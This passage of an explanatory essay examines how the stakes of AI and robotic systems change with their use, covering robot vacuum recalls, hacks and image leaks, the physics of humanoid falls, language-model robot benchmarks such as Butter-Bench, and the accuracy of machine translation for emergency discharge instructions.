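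Recall notices from the US consumer safety regulator, CPSC, show the same hazard in related machines. *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 pool-cleaning robots whose lithium-ion batteries can overheat. *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* covers about 22,000 more, which can short-circuit if someone charges them without the adapter. *Rowenta Recalls Cordless Vacuum Cleaners Due to Risk of Serious Injury* (2026) offers repairs for about 3,660 ordinary cordless vacuums with the same problem. Improving what a machine can recognise would not fix a bad battery, which needs to be replaced with a better one.

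These official notices show that robot vacuums can be involved in serious accidents, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many robots were in use and for how long.

### Photographs from testers' homes

A robot vacuum that uses a camera to recognise dog mess needs training on pictures of real homes. Development versions of the Roomba J7 series took such pictures in 2020, and some of them, including shots of a woman on the toilet and of a young child, ended up on Facebook and the chat app Discord. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) describes the leak, based on an investigation by MIT Technology Review.

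Eileen Guo, who reported the story, told Marketplace that the pictures went from testers' homes to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a company that hires people to label images so that an algorithm can learn from them. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures and posted some of them in online groups.

MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that at least 15 images leaked and describes how nearly a dozen participants in iRobot's data collection reacted. They had agreed to let iRobot use their images for machine learning, but the forms the magazine saw never mentioned that other people would look at the images. One tester, who worked in IT for a bank, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly but still objected to controls so loose that a contractor could export the pictures. The testers contacted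 the magazine after its first article, so they may have been unhappier than most testers.

Angle said that iRobot needed such images to train its object recognition, and that they came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Even if both points are true, the testers the magazine spoke to bore the risk in return for gift cards worth $30 to $120, while later buyers got a robot that avoided more obstacles. iRobot had also encouraged participants to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way, which is a lot to ask of a family for several weeks. A tester could hardly consent for everyone else in the house.

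iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in the 15 images. Neither step could take the pictures back. The labellers had already broken a written non-disclosure agreement by posting them, according to iRobot's account in Security Intelligence, so the rule existed but didn't prevent the leak. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, lists a human as the main cause. The robot itself had done its job, which was to photograph whatever was in front of it.

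### Remote access

In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robots in at least three American homes. One robot chased a dog around a Los Angeles house while abuse came from its speaker, according to an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reported in Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. Another in El Paso, Texas, shouted racial slurs at its owners until they unplugged it. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, changed his account password, but PC Gamer reports that obscenities kept coming from his robot until he switched it off.

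The cause remains uncertain. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). That fits poorly with Swenson's experience, unless the attackers stayed logged in after he changed his password. Later in 2024, the researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn showed that anyone with a phone could hijack an Ecovacs robot by Bluetooth from up to 450 feet away, according to SoS-VO's *Ecovacs Home Robots Can Be Hacked to Spy on Their Owners*. This method doesn't easily explain the May attacks either, because somebody would have had to stand near each of three homes in three states.

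Ecovacs said it would fix the flaws, according to *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners* (Paganini, 2024). More flaws turned up the next year. In *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warns that attackers could send malicious updates to several models, which didn't check whether downloaded code had been tampered with. Ecovacs lists patched versions in its *Security Advisory* (2025) and thanks Giese and his colleagues for finding the problem.

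The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that lists the Ecovacs cases as AI incidents. *Robot Vacuum Security Breach Exposes Privacy Risks* (OECD, 2024) says they qualify because AI guides the robots' navigation and sensing. This is a sensible way to collect cases but a poor way to judge how well the AI works. The hackers got in through weak security, and flawless navigation would not have stopped them from using a robot to chase the dog.

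The DJI fault of February 2026 exposed far more homes. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new Romo with a PlayStation 5 controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted its security token, which proved he owned the robot. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. He could watch live video, turn on microphones and produce floor plans of strangers' homes. TechRadar reported that he could also steer the robots and see their internet addresses, which revealed their approximate locations.

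DroneXL (2026) traces the fault to DJI's message broker, a server that relays messages between the robots and the company's cloud. Each message belongs to a topic, which works like an address, and a user's app receives messages from the topics it subscribes to. The broker checked that Azdoufal had a valid token, but not which topics he was entitled to read. He could therefore receive messages from everyone's robots by subscribing with a wildcard, a symbol that matches many topics at once.

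The cause was a missing permission check, not an AI error. DJI had advertised encrypted video and two-factor authentication for first-time camera access. Encryption protects a message from people who intercept it, but it doesn't help when the server itself sends the message to the wrong person. The server needs to check, for every request, whether the user is allowed to access that robot. TechRadar reported that fixes were on the way. A server fix protects every robot at once, without owners having to install anything.

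Azdoufal reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge and didn't exploit it, so the known harm was small. Someone else might not have reported it. Lichtenberg argues that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit such flaws, which would make this kind of failure more likely even if the robots stayed the same.

### How a camera changes the stakes

The first Roomba was a low-stakes machine because of its small mass, low speed, limited sensors and isolation from any network. The effect of mass and speed is easy to estimate. A robot weighing 3.5 kilograms and moving at 0.3 metres a second, to assume some plausible figures, has a kinetic energy of

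½ × 3.5 × 0.3² ≈ 0.16 joules,

about as much as a 100-gram apple that has fallen 16 centimetres. A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres an hour has roughly 900,000 times as much. The heater fires show that a weak push can still do great harm in the wrong place, but most things in a living room can take it.

The other two limits disappeared as the robots improved. The Romo has a fisheye vision sensor and obstacle detection adapted from DJI's drones, according to PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026). Cameras help a robot avoid cords and pet waste, and an internet connection lets its owner start it or see inside the home while away. The robot's job is still to clean the floor, but its camera and connection can now let a stranger see inside the home too.

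A robot can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher expected loss, as an invented example shows. Two robots each run 300 times a year. One navigates by bumping into things and has no internet connection, while the other has a camera and is online. A run that ends early costs the owner the equivalent of 50 cents, a pet accident $100, and a stranger watching through the camera $6,000.

| Kind of failure | Bumper robot: times a year | Bumper robot: expected loss | Camera robot: times a year | Camera robot: expected loss |
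|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends early | 60 | $30 | 15 | $7.50 |
| Pet accident | 0.3 | $30 | 0.03 | $3 |
| Stranger watches | 0 | $0 | 0.01 | $60 |
| Total | 60.3 | $60 | about 15 | $70.50 |

The camera cuts the error rate from about 20% of runs to 5% and makes pet accidents ten times rarer. The expected loss still rises by $10.50 a year because of an event with a 1% annual chance. In 99 years out of 100, the owner would see only the improvement. A product tester who measured dirt and collisions would also see only the improvement.

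The answer depends heavily on the assumption that a breach does $6,000 of harm. If the harm is only $500, the camera robot's expected loss is $15.50 and it is clearly the better machine. The two robots break even when the harm is $4,950. Nobody has a good dollar figure for the harm to a family when a stranger watches them at home, and it would differ between a glimpse of an empty kitchen and a recording of a child in the bath.

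The 1% figure is just as uncertain. When all the robots depend on one server, their errors are correlated, so even decades without a breach would be weak evidence about the chance of 7,000 breaches at once. An attacker also has more reason to look for a flaw that exposes thousands of homes than one that exposes a single home.

Security varies between makers and between parts of the same product. Mozilla reported that an independent review in 2022 found no security issues in the Roomba i3, but testing a robot can't show what a labelling contractor will do with the pictures it takes. Consumer Reports found that none of the robot vacuum companies it tested deserved high marks for data privacy, and that they were vague about what data they collect.

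Some of the added risk is avoidable, because remote viewing doesn't help a robot clean. The robot can recognise a sock with its own processor, without sending a picture anywhere. DJI lets owners turn off the Romo's video function. Owners who don't want to check on their homes remotely could do this and keep most of the benefit, as long as it also stops intruders from viewing the video.

A robot vacuum with a camera and an internet connection is still small and slow, so the hackers in Los Angeles could frighten a dog with one but would have struggled to injure the dog. Hackers could do more physical harm with a heavier home robot.

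## Household humanoids: the same chores with a heavier machine

Thousands of people have already ordered NEO, a two-legged home robot from the American company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, much more than a robot vacuum. 1X wants it to fold laundry, tidy shelves and clean. An owner might put up with badly folded shirts, just as Roomba owners put up with missed dust. But a machine the height of a person can also fall on somebody and hurt them, however well it folds laundry.

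### What 1X promises

1X opened pre-orders for NEO on 28 October 2025, and customers booked a year's production, 10,000 robots, within five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Customers pay a refundable $200 deposit to order one, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, so the bookings are weak evidence that 10,000 households will pay the full price.

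1X's factory in Hayward, California, started full-scale production in April 2026, but the first robots went to 1X staff, who test them at work and at home. 1X told customers that some would get their robot in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X aimed to reach the first private buyers by the end of the year. That was still the plan in autumn 2026, with deliveries to other countries planned from 2027.

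The first owners of 1X's NEO will get a robot with modest skills. On day one it should open the door for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights, according to *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, by EQT, an investor in 1X. For jobs NEO can't do alone, owners can book "Expert Mode" sessions, in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. These sessions also produce training data. SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* adds that 1X will block cooking altogether at first, which is sensible because it keeps a new machine away from hot oil.

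1X has published little about how well NEO does housework. In its factory announcement, the company reports 17,000 motors built and more than 20 million test cycles in a reliability lab, and calls the product "already better than marketed", but does not report what share of chores NEO completes. In January, 1X (2026) claimed that a new AI model lets NEO attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered, but attempting a task is a low standard.

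### How well the chores go

In an early press trial, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold each garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania reports that a person controlled all of these movements remotely, so the trial shows what the robot's body can do under human control but not how well the robot can do chores on its own.

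Slowness wouldn't matter much if the robot worked alone, for the same reason it didn't matter in the Roomba. But when a person operates it, somebody has to pay for every minute. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, two minutes of folding costs 67 cents a garment. The same worker could fold several garments in that time if they were in the room. 1X may accept that loss for the training data, but a household that relies on Expert Mode is hiring a slow remote cleaner. The operator's wages should be counted in the machine's cost, as should those of the staff who watched the checkout-free shops in the cost of running them.

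Figure, another American maker, has tested its robots without operators in homes where they had not trained. Market Business News reports that its Helix 2.5 system completed 56% of trials in 30 such homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only a finished job counted. A version that had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own results, and Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

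High success rates are hard to reach on long chores. If making a bed takes ten steps and the robot must get all of them right, a 56% success rate corresponds to about 94% on each step, since 0.944 to the tenth power is 0.56. To finish 99 beds in 100, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. An owner can straighten a half-made bed in a minute, so 56% might be good enough for beds if the robot were cheap, but it would be a poor rate for carrying wine glasses. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes the touch sensors and force control in NEO's hands, which should help it grip objects without crushing them, but he thinks the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores need.

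Brooks, the iRobot co-founder, doubts that most demonstrations resemble real homes. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026, he called them "humanoid theater", staged on film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people around. He had seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around nearly any American home, with its steps and clutter. Figure's later trials in 30 real homes partly address his objection, but success at folding towels doesn't show that a robot can cope with a narrow staircase.

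The two sides also disagree about timing. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that the problem was a few years from being solved, while Brooks said the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, as Scientific American reported. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies NEO's onboard computer and Brooks's company, Robust AI, makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories.

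### The energy of a fall

A falling object releases energy equal to mgh, where m is its mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared and h is the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 4-kilogram vacuum that drives off an 18-centimetre step, this is

4 × 9.81 × 0.18 ≈ 7 joules.

NEO's centre of mass is probably about 0.9 metres above the floor when it stands and 0.1 metres when it lies flat. If it topples, the energy is

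30 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 235 joules,

about 33 times as much. The vacuum would have to fall six metres to match it. Heavier humanoids are worse. The German company Neura Robotics makes one called 4NE1, which is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 80 kilograms, according to Inc. Russia (2026). The table assumes that its weight is distributed like NEO's.

| Fall | Mass | Drop of the centre of mass | Energy |
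|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, off one step | 4 kg | 0.18 m | 7 J |
| NEO, onto a level floor | 30 kg | 0.8 m | 235 J |
| 4NE1, onto a level floor | 80 kg | 0.86 m | 675 J |
| NEO, down a 2.6-metre flight of stairs | 30 kg | 3.4 m | 1,000 J |

If NEO fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.68) ≈ 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A fall starting from a five-degree lean would take about 1.2 seconds. An adult might have time to step away, but that is very little time for a toddler or somebody with a walking frame.

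Size matters so much because mass grows with the cube of height, so doubling every length in a robot multiplies its mass by eight. Brooks used this in a September 2025 essay to argue that a full-size robot involves eight times the energy of a half-size one. The energy of a fall grows with the fourth power of the scale, because the centre of mass also starts higher, so doubling the size multiplies that energy by 16. Standing comfortably beside a half-size humanoid at a trade fair therefore teaches a person little about the danger from a full-size one.

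The motors can add to the energy of the fall. Brooks explains that current humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to push energy into the body whenever it starts to tip. If this works, the legs get rid of the extra energy against the ground within a few hundred milliseconds. Otherwise, the legs are moving fast with nothing to push against and can hit anyone nearby very hard. People instead walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step and return it in the next.

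### Brooks's prediction and the makers' replies

Brooks (2026) predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that, through the end of 2035, walking humanoids "will remain too unsafe to be in close proximity to real humans" unless somebody invents new types of mechanical systems. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, which few kitchens allow. He has built humanoids since 1992 and once stood much too close to Agility Robotics' Digit robot when it fell over. He bases his prediction on mechanics and experience and gives no injury rate.

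The makers' simplest reply is to build a lighter robot. At 30 kilograms, NEO weighs less than half as much as many people of its height, which halves the energy of a fall. Brooks takes the trend towards light robots as a sign that the makers agree with him about the danger, but says such robots can't carry much or support an elderly person. NEO is advertised as able to lift 70 kilograms and carry about 25, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*, which is more than Brooks suggests. But a 25-kilogram load that drops one metre releases another 245 joules, so a fully loaded NEO would be about as dangerous in a fall as a robot of nearly twice its weight.

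Brooks's objection about supporting people is harder to answer. Suppose the feet of the 30-kilogram NEO extend 12 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. A steady forward push of about 27 newtons (30 × 9.81 × 0.12 / 1.3) at a height of 1.3 metres would tip it unless it leaned into the push or took a step. That is roughly the weight of three bags of sugar, and someone who stumbles and grabs the robot will pull much harder. The light body that makes NEO safer for laundry therefore makes it less suited to supporting people, the work that families need most. Brooks regards care of the elderly as one of the main arguments for human-shaped robots, but he has yet to see one repeatedly help a person out of bed or onto a toilet.

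NEO also has a soft body in a knitted suit. Padding reduces the force of a blow by stopping it over a longer distance. If a 50-joule blow lands on someone's shoulder and the padding compresses by one centimetre, the average force is 50 / 0.01 = 5,000 newtons. If the padding compresses by four centimetres, the force falls to 1,250 newtons. But padding can't help much if the robot knocks a person down a flight of stairs.

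Tendon drives pull the joints with cords, so the heavy motors can sit outside the limbs. 1X uses them throughout NEO and describes the movement as safe and quiet. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) puts the motors of its factory humanoid, AIR, in the torso, so that the arms are light and give way on contact. An arm with an effective mass of one kilogram moving at two metres a second has two joules of kinetic energy, while one of four kilograms has eight. But moving the motors to the torso doesn't change the robot's total mass, so it softens a blow from the arm but does little to soften a fall. Embodied AI dealt with falls separately by giving AIR wheels, which it says are more stable on flat factory floors. This fits Brooks's forecast that future humanoids will have wheels for feet, although most homes with stairs would need something else.

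### A language model at the controls

A robot with good balance can still fall if it decides to walk off a landing. Several makers use a language model to plan what a robot does and a second model to turn the plan into movements. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested only the planning in *Butter-Bench*. Their company, Andon Labs, used six language models to control a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a base from iRobot. It has a camera and lidar but no arms, so people had to place things on its tray.

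The models could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and send messages. Each model attempted six office errands five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or the layout drove the robot remotely with the same tools.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages by the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
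| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models, 40%, while the people averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robots, scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini.

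Some individual scores are weak evidence. The researchers attribute Claude's 60% on route planning mostly to luck, because failed attempts let the robot drift around a corner until the kitchen was in range. With only five runs, a model that never succeeded could have a true success rate as high as 45%. The zero for noticing an absent recipient is more convincing because all six models failed every time, 30 runs in all. Even people had difficulty waiting for confirmation, partly because the messaging system was awkward, but Grok 4 left for its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived.

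The failures most relevant to a heavier robot were not scored. One model drove the robot down stairs because it had not been told the robot had wheels. Telling it this made it avoid stairs, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every physical limit of a more complex machine in advance. Models also confused stairs with ramps. Once, a model tried to warn people about some stairs by moving closer to photograph them, and its clumsy steering took the robot over the edge. A fall like this means a repair bill for a small wheeled robot, but a humanoid that fell onto somebody on the stairs could kill them.

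Newer models have replaced all six, so the 40% doesn't show what a language model can do now. Researchers have started testing the newer models on robots, and some have changed the tests. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) compares four models on a benchmark called RoboColiseum, which scores the outcome regardless of the model's own assessment of whether it has finished. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) argues that most earlier robot tests suit systems trained by imitation, and that general-purpose agents need tests designed differently.

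### When switching off is not safe

Factory and warehouse robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. Cutting the power also stops a robot vacuum safely, because it is already resting on the floor. A walking robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, had a milder version of this problem with Baxter, a fixed two-armed robot whose arms could drop onto a worker when they lost power. Its engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a strong brake. Brooks thinks something comparable might be possible for a falling humanoid, but nobody has invented it yet.

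A fall on stage in June 2026 shows how awkward the problem is. Neura's robot walked out at the Computex trade fair in Taiwan with a tray of hardware from the chipmaker Qualcomm, and soon fell backwards. According to Inc. Russia, Qualcomm said a lost connection had triggered a safe-fall mode. If that is right, the 80-kilogram robot fell to the floor because its designers intended it to respond to the fault that way.

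ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, requires makers to assess a robot's hazards and reduce the risks. That is harder when the robot can hurt someone by stopping as well as by moving. Another standard is being prepared for industrial robots that must balance actively. A commenter on Brooks's essay, writing as an Agility employee, said that work to extend the industrial standards to humanoids was under way and that makers could keep robots and workers apart for now. The commenter called 24 months a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely work outside its enclosure in a factory. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not. Even if Agility meets that estimate, a family can't fence off a robot that is supposed to clear the table, and children don't get the training that factory workers do.

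The owner's savings can't settle how many injuries are acceptable, either. Suppose a humanoid does five chores a day and each leaves its owner $1 better off, for a total of $1,825 a year. If a serious injury costs $100,000, the robot breaks even at one injury every 55 years. At that rate, 10,000 homes would have about 180 serious injuries a year, many of them to visitors and children who had no say in the purchase.

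Showing that a robot meets even that lax threshold would take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that injuries happen less than once per 55 years of use, a maker needs about 165 robot-years without an injury. A hundred robots in employees' homes would take around 20 months to accumulate that much use. Ten thousand in customers' homes would take six days, but the customers would bear the risk.

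## Machine translation: one system, low and high stakes

Home robots became more dangerous as their makers added cameras, weight and legs. Machine translation, software that turns text in one language into another, can become more dangerous when the same software is put to a different use. Someone who uses it to read a foreign web page risks little more than misunderstanding the page. A doctor who uses the same free program to translate a patient's instructions may send that patient home with the wrong advice about a medicine, even if the program makes no more mistakes than it did on the web page.

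### Rough translations that readers liked

Church and Hovy (1991), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation*, argued that how good a translation system looks in a test often depends on what people choose to use it for. Their paper, published in a journal in 1993, gives six criteria for a good application, none of which is a minimum accuracy. The application should set reasonable expectations, make economic sense, attract its intended users, use the machine's strengths without competing with people's, make clear what the system can and can't do, and move the field towards a sensible long-term goal.

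The most obvious application at the time was to have a professional correct the machine's draft until it matched human work. Church and Hovy thought this was a poor choice. In a Canadian government trial, translating from scratch was faster than correcting the machine's drafts, and none of the participants wanted to keep using the software. One text contained a very long list of crop varieties, and the software put a French article in front of many of the names. The editor had to delete the articles and fix the capital letters, which probably took longer than translating the list by hand.

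Between 1963 and 1973, researchers at two nuclear research centres, in Italy and Tennessee, read uncorrected machine translations from a Georgetown University system. Bozena Henisz-Dostert surveyed these readers near the end of that period. They judged the texts 21% unintelligible and said they took almost twice as long to read as original English. Yet 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would, and 87% preferred it to human translation if the human version took three times as long. Some liked being able to throw away a dull text without feeling they had wasted a translator's work. Readers also asked the developers to keep the mistranslation "waterfalls" for "cascades" because it amused them.

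The survey probably missed people who had given up on the service, so the 96% may be too high. Unlike a hospital patient, these readers presumably knew their subjects well enough to recognise nonsense, and they could ignore a text that made no sense.

Church received several emails a day in French. He and Hovy proposed an even more modest tool that would print an English word under each important French one. Their system would have labelled *nom* (name) as "behalf" and *société* (company) as "society", because it had learned from Canadian parliamentary debates. A reader with a little French could still work out that the phrase meant "the name of his company", since the original French was right above the mistaken English.

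People still commonly use machine translation to get the gist of a text. *Introduction to translation technology*, a US government guide, recommends the European Commission's online translator for this, or as a starting point for a human-quality translation. Someone reading a web page can look at the pictures, check another site or give up, and rarely does anything drastic because of one sentence.

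### The same software in an emergency department

Patients leaving an emergency department usually get a sheet that explains what is wrong, which medicines to take and when to come back. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 such sheets, containing 647 sentences, through Google Translate. Bilingual translators turned the results back into English, and two clinicians judged whether each sentence had kept its meaning and whether any mistake could hurt the patient.

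The software translated 92% of sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Potentially harmful errors appeared in 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones. One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning the patient should stop taking it until they spoke to their kidney doctor. In the Chinese translation, this became an instruction to keep taking it, an error the clinicians rated as life-threatening.

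Each patient gets a whole sheet, so the risk per patient is higher than the 2% rate per sentence. With about six and a half sentences per sheet, randomly scattered errors would put at least one potentially harmful mistake in 14% of the Spanish sheets and 41% of the Chinese ones. The true shares are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult sheets. The researchers also deliberately picked extra sheets with medication changes, so ordinary sheets may be easier.

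HealthDay's *Can Google Help Bridge Language Gaps Between Doctors, Patients?* (2019) made the results sound safer by reporting that 2% and 8% of the inaccurate translations could do harm. Those figures are shares of all sentences, and the shares among the inaccurate ones were 28% and 40%. Khoong still cautiously supported using Google Translate, telling HealthDay it was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all".

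Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) got less encouraging results in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* because they tested more languages. They translated 20 common instructions and asked 20 volunteers who weren't health workers or professional linguists to explain what each one meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of ratings for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

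Only two Armenian speakers took part, so the true figure for Armenian could be from about 38% to 71%. The volunteers had also lived in the United States for 23 years on average and spoke good English, which would have helped them guess the meaning of garbled instructions. A recent immigrant might have understood less.

### Newer tools, including language models

Google Translate has changed since those studies, and people now also translate with general-purpose language models. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 on discharge instructions. Both tools got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese but did worse in Russian. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, reports Russian accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of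 instruction sets.

A language model also did best in a smaller test. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four instruction sheets, each translated into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators found five potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's. But each tool produced only 12 translations, and a tool that made a harmful error in one sheet out of five would still have about a 7% chance of getting through 12 without one. The study used versions from September 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced, so the tools available to hospitals today may be better than these results suggest.

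Unlike these tests, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of the same sheets. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, and professional translators each translated 34 real sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital into four languages. Other translators then graded the sheets' 148 sections without knowing which version was which. The hospital had also considered a language model but preferred the translation system after a small trial, partly because its technical staff feared that a language model would make things up.

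| Language | Sections with a clinically important error: machine | Professional | Whole sheets with at least one: machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets contained an error that the graders thought could delay care or worse. In Spanish, the machine did as well as the professionals when graded by section. The difference between 24% and 12% of whole sheets is eight sheets against four, too few to show a real difference. In Somali, nearly every section the machine translated had a serious mistake.

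These rates are much higher than those Khoong and colleagues found, partly because a section has several sentences and partly because the graders used a different scale. Different people also graded each language, so comparing machine with professional translation within a language is more reliable than comparing one language with another. Even so, these results show that average accuracy across languages is almost useless to a hospital, because a system that does well on average can be fine for most patients and dangerous for the few who speak Somali.

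### Errors that neither side can read

Translation errors are unusually hard to detect because often nobody in the room can read both the doctor's English sheet and the patient's translation. By contrast, a Roomba's owner can see dust on the floor, and a programmer can at least run the code.

Some translation errors are obvious. In Taira and colleagues' study, the Armenian translation of an instruction about ibuprofen said to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain. A patient who read that would be puzzled and might call the hospital. "Keep taking kidney medicine" is much more dangerous because it sounds like something a doctor would write. Crude mistakes can therefore do less harm than plausible ones, and more fluent software may make the remaining errors harder to notice.

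Omissions are even harder to spot. One sheet in the Seattle study described a "yellow zone", in which the patient feels unwell and needs to take rescue medication. The translation kept the part about feeling unwell but dropped the instruction to take the medication. Someone reading only the translation would not notice that anything was missing.

Doctors who don't know a script can also hand out a translation without noticing that its layout makes it unreadable. When Taira and colleagues prepared their Farsi worksheet, the text ran from left to right instead of right to left, and the first volunteer couldn't read it.

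Translating the output back into English with the same software is a weak check. In Spanish, "hold the kidney medicine" became an instruction to keep it. A program that confused the two meanings could confuse them again when translating back, so the doctor would see "hold" and be reassured. Khoong and colleagues used human translators for this step. The error is also systematic, so every patient whose doctor writes "hold" could get the same bad advice. It is safer to write "stop taking", and the researchers advise clinicians to avoid jargon, colloquial English and complicated grammar. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had about 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages, although an English reader would easily have understood many of them.

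In October 2017, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker because of a mistranslated Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic under a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, and Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The police questioned him for several hours before realising the mistake and releasing him. Facebook had built the feature to help people follow each other's posts, where an odd translation is at worst embarrassing. Any Arabic speaker could have corrected the error in seconds, but no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

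Software can sometimes help by flagging output that a person should check. Taum-Meteo, a system that Canada used to translate weather forecasts, was designed to flag translations that needed a professional's attention. In the 1980s it handled about 80% of the text alone and passed on the rest, according to Church and Hovy. Weather forecasts use few words in predictable ways, so this was much easier than it would be with a doctor's notes.

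### The American rule on human review

US regulations put a person in the loop for critical medical text. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, at 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). A health provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any of these conditions applies:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English;
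- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A sheet about medicines will nearly always meet the second condition and often the third, while a notice about the hospital café might meet none. The rule therefore depends on what the translation is for, as Church and Hovy recommended, and the same program can need a reviewer for one document and not for another. The rule applies to almost every organisation in the US health care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025), which campaigns for access to health care.

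The government based its case for review on accuracy. When it proposed the rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services acknowledged that translation software had improved but warned that errors could still have serious consequences, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The final rule sets no acceptance threshold, so a system that matched professionals in every language would still need a reviewer, as would one that got nine out of ten Somali sections wrong.

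The rule still appears to be in force. The government's online edition of the code, which is not the official legal version, still included it on 20 July 2026. A federal court had struck down parts of the same 2024 regulations, but only those on gender identity, and the health department, HHS, said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination. In late July, HHS stopped treating policies that unintentionally harm one group more than another as violations of its regulations under Title VI, an older civil rights law. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* says this change is limited to Title VI, so it does not change the wording of the translation rule.

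Reviewing a translation takes time, and the patient is about to go home. Martos and colleagues write that hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation in 90 to 120 minutes but more often wait several days. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) says that discharge instructions are rarely translated in time, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English got instructions in that language. Most of these patients get English instructions. When clinicians do try to translate, they often use tools such as Google Translate informally, according to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026).

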